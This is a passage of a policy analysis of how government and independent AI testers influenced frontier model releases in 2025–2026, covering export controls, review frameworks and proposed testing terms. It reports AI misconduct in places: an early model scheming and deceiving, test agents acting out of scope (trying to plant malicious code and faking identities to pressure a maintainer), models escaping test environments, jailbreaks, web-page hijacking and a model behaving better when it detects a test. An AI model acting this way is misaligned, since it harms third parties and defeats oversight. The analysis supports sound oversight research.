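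The rise from minutes to hours is a before-and-after comparison, so it includes any improvements the companies' own staff would have made without AISI's advice. The testers may also have improved, in which case the published figure would understate the progress. For example, if they had become twice as fast in a year, safeguards that now hold for six hours would have held for 12 against the previous year's testers.

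A difference-in-differences study would need similar companies that the institutes had not tested. The main candidates are developers that let anyone download their models, but users can often remove those models' safeguards, so the results would differ for reasons unrelated to testing. A better study might compare safeguards within one company, to see whether defences against biological misuse, which AISI attacked for months, improved faster than defences in areas it did not test. Even then, companies probably put most effort into the areas that also worry the institutes, and an improvement to a shared classifier would strengthen defences in both tested and untested areas.

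Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to differences between the British and American institutes' tests. If the institutes reach different conclusions about a model, its developer can easily choose the more convenient one.

### Advice not to deploy Claude Opus 4

A company gives up much less by repairing a safeguard than by holding back a model. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave the best-known advice to hold one back in 2025. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version internally or externally.

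Anthropic did not release that version. In May 2025 it released a later version of Claude Opus 4 and published Apollo's advice in the system card, the safety document released with the model. According to the card, Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to a problem that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said it had largely corrected this in later training.

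If that is right, the version Apollo objected to would not have been released anyway. Developers discard early versions of every model, so counting this one as abandoned would exaggerate Apollo's effect. The advice may have made Anthropic take the problem more seriously or test the correction more carefully, but the only evidence of Anthropic's reasons comes from Anthropic itself. Apollo's advice did inform the public, because Anthropic chose to publish it.

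### The restriction of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. It gave access to selected organisations so they could secure their software. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

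AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the restriction. Anthropic could have heard some of them earlier in private, but it attributed its decision to the model's abilities, which its own staff had been measuring. AISI's work more plausibly affected how other people saw the decision. Security experts cited the findings widely, and the findings gave outsiders a reason to believe a warning they might otherwise have taken for advertising.

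In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards that send risky requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed the general public's access to this class of model by about two months. The institutes' earlier work on classifiers may have contributed to the safeguards. If so, counting only delays would understate the institutes' effect on the release.

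OpenAI also delayed a release in August 2026, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The same week, it said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, one of its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. That accident, rather than advice from an outside tester, seems to have caused the slowdown.

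### When a test caused the harm

AISI's own testing led to an accident. The institute had given models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards to see what they could do. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI's investigators found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

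The clearest change was to the institute's own methods. It stopped the related tests, began tightening the rules on internet access and added monitoring that can interrupt an agent as it acts. By October, internet access was no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. AISI's findings were only part of the reason. Five days before AISI published them, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real computer systems from a badly configured test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses both sets of incidents together, so it is hard to tell what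 AISI's findings added.

Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, also behaved better in a simulation, taking severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company warned that the simulation does not predict behaviour in the real world. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI's report, so much of the improvement was probably already under way.

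AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (IT Pro, 2026) reports that this was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic had not explained its decision, and the American government is at least as likely a cause as a desire to punish a critic. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official who called this the policy for every new frontier (most advanced) model.

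Whatever the reason, AISI missed the period when its advice could most easily have changed the model. Advisory reviewers in other fields usually have a legal right to see the project, but AISI can see a model only if the developer, and now perhaps another government, agrees.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an American nonprofit, tests advanced models and reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first of these reviews was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Because METR publishes its criticisms and describes the revisions, these reviews are the closest thing AI testing has to a recorded baseline.

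In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It examined Anthropic's February 11 version and a March 3 revision, and expected the public version to follow the revision. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from the same model automating research was very low. METR thought the argument relied too heavily on a small staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested the model was not capable enough. Anthropic again prepared a revised version.

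These fixes changed only a document. Claude Opus 4.6 was already on the market, and METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. Better support for that conclusion could still matter later, since a company that has to count its survey answers correctly may notice sooner when the answers start to change.

The October 2026 review was harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were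 one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact parts of it but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's argument without being able to inspect much of the evidence behind it.

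Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. This was a large change, but Anthropic announced it on October 15, five days before the review appeared, so the review's publication cannot have caused it. The company linked the change to a promise it had made in September. The draft review or METR's earlier complaints may have influenced Anthropic, but a series of incidents with AI agents had also increased public pressure for independent checks.

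The new terms removed the veto. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides define in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers were free to state their main conclusions and to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping rival developers. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought they might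 already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. METR published that judgement in November, too late to affect how Anthropic had handled those models in July.

While preparing for METR's review, Anthropic had already found an incident that it had previously missed. In July, the company had searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and found the three incidents it disclosed. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company notified the organisations affected. This is a well-documented case of anticipation, because Anthropic itself traced the discovery to these preparations.

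### Single tests and continuing work

Supporters of the institutes can reply that the most useful work is continuous, so changed release decisions are the wrong thing to look for. The companies state this view most plainly. OpenAI wrote that continuing collaboration can go deeper and be more valuable than a one-off test before release, and Anthropic wrote that it lets testers learn a system well enough to find complex flaws. AISI describes its work with both companies as ongoing. METR (2026) made a related argument in a June progress report, that regular assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its release.

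The record supports part of this. CAISI found the two flaws by persisting after others might have stopped, and AISI's weekly rounds with OpenAI produced more documented changes than any single evaluation. Risk also fell most at the banks whose supervisors asked the most questions. A company is more likely to act on criticism while it can still easily change a prototype than in the last week before a release.

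But companies have a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, since a tester who is always helping with the next version never has to give a verdict on the current one. French ethics committees had a similar difficulty with studies they had helped to design. Continuing work also makes the testers' influence harder to measure. If AISI helps OpenAI fix a flaw in a prototype in June, the flaw will be gone from the July release, and the public record won't show that anything changed.

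## What happened in 2026 when export controls stood behind a voluntary AI review?

Most of the changes that government testers have won from AI companies were voluntary repairs to safeguards. In June 2026, the US government went further and delayed public access to two of the most advanced models, first through an order against Anthropic and two weeks later through a request that OpenAI followed. The order relied on export-control law, which then backed a voluntary review that officials were still designing.

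### The executive order

In early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a draft executive order with a voluntary review window of 90 days. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on fears in the industry that a voluntary system could turn into licensing and help China catch up.

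Trump signed a revised version on June 2. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The wait before public release could therefore be longer than 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. Agencies had until August 1 to design the details.

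Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the review provisions to create a mandatory licence. This disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and it did so ten days later.

### What the directive required

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

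The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies Lutnick's letter to Anthropic as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a single company needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic had to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

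The letter required a licence only for serving foreigners. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide, including for Americans.

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Anthropic had already complied on the evening the letter arrived. A company that defies such an order risks immediate prosecution, while a court may take months to decide whether the order is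 lawful, so even an order with a weak legal basis can work as a backstop.

Officials also skipped the consultation between departments that ordinary licence applications go through. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require this consultation.

### What prompted it

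The most likely trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick wrote. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. TechYes repeats another account, which the White House has not confirmed, that a group linked to China had gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not mentioned China when they discussed the controls.

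The government had examined Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AISI among those who tried to break the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak. There is no public sign that government testers advised against the release, so Anthropic does not seem to have ignored their advice. The later report seems to have caused the suspension. The earlier review may have contributed, since officials who knew how well the model could hack had more reason to worry about a gap in its safeguards.

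Anthropic thought the gap was minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Kessler told Congress that assessing models is CAISI's job. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Even strong safeguards can have a gap, so Kessler and Anthropic could both be right. Outsiders would need the government's evaluation to judge whether this gap justified a recall.

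*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The order came only three days after the model's release, so officials presumably made the requests during those days and Lutnick wrote when they failed. If so, the government made nearly the same demand twice, first without legal force and then with it, and only the second worked. The report is second-hand, however, and relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

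### What Anthropic changed

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers got it back the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier now blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic often patches flaws that outsiders report, so it might have fixed this one anyway. It probably would not have acted as fast, or accepted as many false alarms, for a flaw it considered minor.

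For future models, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises continued nearly two years of cooperation, so the directive can explain only part of the package.

### OpenAI's limited launch

On the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to limit the launch while the administration worked on its framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.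 TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials approved customers case by case and wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could use the models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on launch day that the company had been planning to give everyone access. Developers rarely say publicly what they would have done without a reviewer's intervention. His statement is weaker evidence than a plan recorded before the request, because he made it afterward and had some reason to blame the government for a delay. But it fits the other accounts, and no one seems to have offered a different explanation.

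Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House cleared a general launch in early July after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI set the launch for July 9. Neither side seems to have described any changes to the models as a result of the testing.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Three days after release | Before general release |
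| Government's approach | Reported requests, then an order | A request |
| Company's response | Refused the requests, obeyed the order | Agreed |
| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Known change to the product | New classifier | None |

### A framework few people have read

White House officials said they had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 4 they went through it with invited companies, but they did not publish it.

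Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers closed models, which users can access only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Several offices share the review, and the government must store the models securely and log who uses them.

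Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to their final form. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves little time to act on the results. A company can easily retrain a prototype, but a month before launch its practical choices are usually to add a safeguard, limit access or wait. The framework therefore seems better suited to delaying releases than to changing models.

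Companies are less able to plan for a review when its threshold is secret. Danish pig farmers could plan herds just below the threshold for a full assessment because they knew where it was. An AI company that does not know the threshold cannot plan around it, whether the effect would be good or bad. Semafor reported that firms outside the briefings may not volunteer at all because they know too little about the terms.

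Publishing a benchmark of hacking ability might help attackers or let companies train their models to score well on it, so there is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay private, according to TechRadar. These risks are a weaker reason for withholding the list of participants, the legal basis or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit the campaign group filed on September 1 to obtain such information. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

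### Testing in America first

The executive order left it unclear whether allied governments could be "trusted partners". This became a problem in September, when AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes fears among British officials that American companies were turning protectionist to please the administration. But according to IT Pro, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only about a week earlier, so if Washington already had a rule against sharing, it did not stop OpenAI.

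Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to let American officials test new models first. An official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Reuters gave a more practical reason in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), reporting that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

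The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed this request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Companies could again give AISI early access without upsetting Washington. The request had been public for a few weeks at most, and nobody has shown which models AISI missed because of it. Even so, it shows a drawback of backstop power not seen in the other fields. A government that can block a product can also press its developer to shut out a different reviewer, and AISI has no legal means of resisting.

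### Is it a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licence. But he argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The clearance of GPT-5.6 in July looked much like a permit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing", so this reading does not depend on party.

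Conner worries most about favouritism. With no published criteria, a president could give early access to the Republican National Committee and deny it to the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while a rival's goes ahead. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner allows that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. The system also only partly resembles licensing. A licensing authority normally decides on every product of a certain kind, whereas here the public knows of two interventions, and the framework leaves out open models and probably many smaller companies. "Discretionary veto" may be a more accurate term, though such a veto is not obviously better than a licence.

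Sacks warned in May that a voluntary review could become licensing, and that now looks partly right. But Commerce took its blocking power from existing export law, not from the order Sacks opposed, and could have done so even if Trump had never signed an order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that dropping the draft would leave officials to deal with companies through back channels, and that a government without a settled process would overreact when a threat appeared.

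The best case for a short voluntary review came before these events. On May 5, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that companies let CAISI test models with significant new abilities for two or three weeks before release. Other agencies could then help hospitals, local governments and small businesses prepare for the attacks the model might make possible. Ball and Frazier expected companies to agree, partly to avoid blame if a model they had kept from testers later caused harm. On this view, the main benefit is the delay, which gives defenders time to prepare even if the developer changes nothing. Counting changes to the model would therefore miss most of what the review achieves.

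They wanted publicly disclosed tests by CAISI, but the administration's order provides for a classified benchmark under the National Security Agency. They also doubted that the president could legally force companies to take part. They considered three laws, including the Defense Production Act, but not the export controls that Commerce used five weeks later.

Others think a voluntary system is too weak without a law behind it. Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the House committee, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward if it chose not to. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing mandatory. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

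The June directive supports this criticism. It applied to foreigners' access, and it worked as a general recall only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. A company with good identity checks could have kept selling the model to Americans, however dangerous it was. Export controls are also a poor fit for harms unrelated to foreign military intelligence. The alternative, a statute, would need agreement in Congress, and a bad one could be hard to repeal.

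Officials defend their actions as fast and flexible. Kessler told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models and that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. In this view, officials had just learned that someone could get past the safeguards of a powerful hacking tool already in use worldwide. They stopped it within days, worked with the company on a repair, and lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Normal rule-making would probably have taken longer.

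That is a decent defence of having an emergency power, but it does not show that this emergency was real. Kessler also undercut the claim that the review is voluntary when he told Bera that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the order's pathway.

### How much of the effect was the threat?

The two delays are the largest known effects of any government intervention on the release of American AI models. OpenAI most likely agreed because of the threat of an order. Anthropic reportedly refused a request before the government had used export controls against a model, and OpenAI accepted a request two weeks after the government did so. Conner thinks OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to its rival.

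Two requests to two companies are not enough to establish how much the threat of export controls mattered. Anthropic would have had to withdraw a model that, by its own account, it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas OpenAI only had to postpone a wider launch. OpenAI also had a contract with the Defense Department and less of a quarrel with the administration. Companies sometimes hold models back without any order, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. If OpenAI would have accepted a 10-day delay without the threat, the threat accounts for only 3 of the 13 days. There is no earlier response to compare because the government had made no such request to an American company before June.

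Both delays also happened before the framework existed, so they are evidence about improvised pressure, not about the review system that followed. The framework's own effect will be hard to observe. If Commerce issued no more orders, companies might be fixing problems early for fear of one, reviewers might be finding little to object to, or companies might have stopped volunteering their models. Outsiders couldn't tell which without a list of participants and a record of what reviewers asked for.

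The directive could also make companies less candid. CAISI is part of the department that issued it, so a company that shows CAISI a weakness now has to consider whether this might lead to a recall. Gene therapy researchers in the 1990s had a similar reason to keep bad news from a reviewer that might publicise it. So far, Anthropic has publicly promised to share more with the government. But it made that promise in a settlement with officials who had just taken its best model off the market, so the promise does not show what the company would have shared with a reviewer who could only advise.

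## Which terms would give AI testing agreements more effect?

The White House's framework for testing AI models is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether its terms would make companies act on what testers find. Other agreements and laws are public, and the evidence from dams, banks and medical trials suggests which terms matter. That evidence needs some adjusting before it can be applied to AI models, which differ from all three.

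### How far the older evidence transfers

The median environmental impact statement takes 3.6 years, more than 40 times as long as the 30 days in the White House framework. In a month, a company can add a filter or limit who gets a model, but it probably can't retrain a large model and test it again. A 30-day review is therefore unlikely to lead to major redesigns like the new routes for Danish roads.

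AI products also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a 30-day wait would use up about a third of a model's time as the newest version. A month matters much less to the builder of a dam that will stand for decades. Testers who could make an AI company wait would have a lot of leverage, but the company would also have a strong reason not to sign the agreement.

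Nobody can move a finished dam, but after releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed two flaws in it within a business day. This weakens the case for a long wait before release and strengthens the case for letting testers continue afterwards. But a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, or undo an attack that happened before the fix. A wait makes most sense where those are the main dangers.

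US agencies also make tens of thousands of NEPA decisions a year, while only five companies have announced testing agreements with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. That is too few for a difference-in-differences study, especially because the companies watch each other closely. But each evaluation can produce several findings, so researchers could still study hundreds of findings.

Bank supervision is the closest match to AI testing, since the same examiners return to a small number of large firms and work from confidential records. Asking hard questions seemed to work there, which is encouraging for AI testers, but the supervisors also had legal powers that AI testers lack.

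### When testers start and what they see

The executive order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, according to its text in the Federal Register, so a company that handed over its model for two days would still fit the order's description. Some industry officials had pushed for a maximum of 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

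When testing starts probably matters more than how long it lasts. AISI, the British institute, attacked OpenAI's prototypes for about three months, while they were still easy to change. An agreement could provide for similar early testing and keep the last weeks for a final check by people who had not helped with the design. CAISI's agreements already cover testing before release and continued assessment afterwards, according to CIO Dive.

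The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. A report that arrives on release day comes too late to improve the release, but the European Commission can back up the code by fining companies and pressing them to withdraw a model.

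Testers and auditors also get different levels of access. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. A new Illinois law, SB 315, will entitle auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though the developer can still impose security and confidentiality rules.

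California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires less. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use any. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it could exclude a very capable model trained with fewer. State officials must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a covered model.

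### A baseline and a written reply

The easiest term to add would be a recorded baseline, which no public agreement or law seems to require. Before testers get access, the company would write down the release date, who will get the model, its safeguards, and which weaknesses the company already knows about and plans to fix. An outside body would hold the document and publish it later. Much of this work is routine, since Anthropic has already given government testers a list of known weaknesses.

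A company could distort its baseline, for example by leaving out fixes it had already scheduled and later crediting them to the testers. An auditor could catch some of this by checking the baseline against internal records from the same week.

A duty to reply would require the company to say in writing, for each finding, whether it had fixed the problem, would fix it later or disagreed. The US transport department owes accident investigators such replies, and the main benefit is that weak reasons become visible. The audit reports in Illinois will contain recommendations as well as a verdict on compliance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so a duty to reply could apply to those recommendations.

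A voluntary agreement from September 2026 also covers follow-up. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The committee reports to nobody outside the company, so the public would not learn which problems it had decided to leave unfixed.

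### Publication, retesting and a condition for delay

SB 53 requires large developers to publish, before or at release, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same requirement, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A company could satisfy the rule on evaluators by writing that two organisations had tested the model for three weeks, without saying what they found or whether anything changed.

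New York may eventually ask for more, because the final version of its law gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

An agreement could let testers rerun every successful attack after the repair, and again after each major update. Retesting matters because promised fixes may not be made or may not work. Some French medical researchers never made the corrections they had agreed to, and even an honest AI company can mistakenly believe it has fixed a flaw. California requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework determines what counts as substantial, and nobody has to repeat the original attack.

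A condition for delay would state in advance which findings hold up a release, and for how long. The executive order has no such condition, and participating developers keep control over timing, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 offers a way to get one. It requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which must explain how they review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a company promised in its framework not to release a model while testers could get past certain safeguards, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. The company could still drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

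### Proposals for independent audits

California and New York considered compulsory audits but dropped them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Illinois kept its audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that annual audits will begin there on January 1, 2028, with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing the reports.

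The Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own safety framework, which Cooley (2026) describes as a shift from documenting safety processes to showing that they work. This is useful, but a company with a weak framework could pass every year, much as a polluting plant can pass the chemical industry's audits.

Congress may stop the Illinois audits before they start. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft House bill by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), includes a section on advanced AI and would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If a bill like this became law in early 2027 and covered the Illinois act, companies could skip the first two annual audits.

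An auditor that depends on a developer's fees also has a reason to keep that developer happy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work, act as assessors while government agencies still make the final decision. It objects that the National Security Agency both sets the secret threshold for "covered" models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The research centres would be independent of the companies but not of the Defense Department, which buys AI models and has already quarrelled with Anthropic over their use.

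### Thirty days in an invented test

Suppose a company called Larch plans to release a model to everyone on day 30. On day 0 it files a baseline that lists the release date, its safeguards and four known weaknesses, with a repair date for each. The testers then get the model, with and without safeguards. Under their agreement, if one method gets past nearly all the safeguards in under two hours, Larch will delay the release until getting past them takes the testers at least six hours, but for no more than 14 days.

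| Finding | Reported | In the baseline? | Larch's response | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded requests get past the filter on biological weapons | Day 4 | Yes, repair due on day 25 | Fixed on day 9 | Held on day 11 |
| Hidden text on a web page can hijack the model | Day 7 | No | Fixed on day 13, and again on day 20 | Failed on day 15, held on day 22 |
| One method beats nearly all safeguards in 90 minutes | Day 12 | No | Added monitoring on day 30 | Took 9 hours on day 32 |
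| The model finds flaws in factory software better than Larch had reported | Day 15 | No | Deferred to the next version, due on day 90 | Due on day 90 |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Day 19 | No | Disputed: Larch calls the test unrealistic | None |

Larch releases the model on day 33. An outsider with only the replies would see that Larch fixed three of the five findings. The baseline shows that Larch was going to fix the coded requests before release anyway, so testing changed at most two of the five problems in the released model. Testing also delayed the release by three days. Without the retest on day 15, the public record would have listed a repair that did not work.

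On day 90, anyone could check whether Larch had kept its promise about the factory software. The disputed finding would stay open, with the testers' evidence and Larch's reasons side by side, and another laboratory could try a more realistic test.

The file would not show whether Larch would have found the web-page flaw itself a month later, or what it repaired before day 0 because it expected testers. More cases would make the first question easier to answer. Larch's baseline listed three weaknesses that the testers never reported, which can serve as a rough comparison group. Across 40 evaluations, researchers could check whether companies fixed reported weaknesses faster than unreported ones of similar severity. This comparison might slightly overstate the testers' effect, because the weaknesses they find may also be the easiest to repair.

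### Objections to stronger terms

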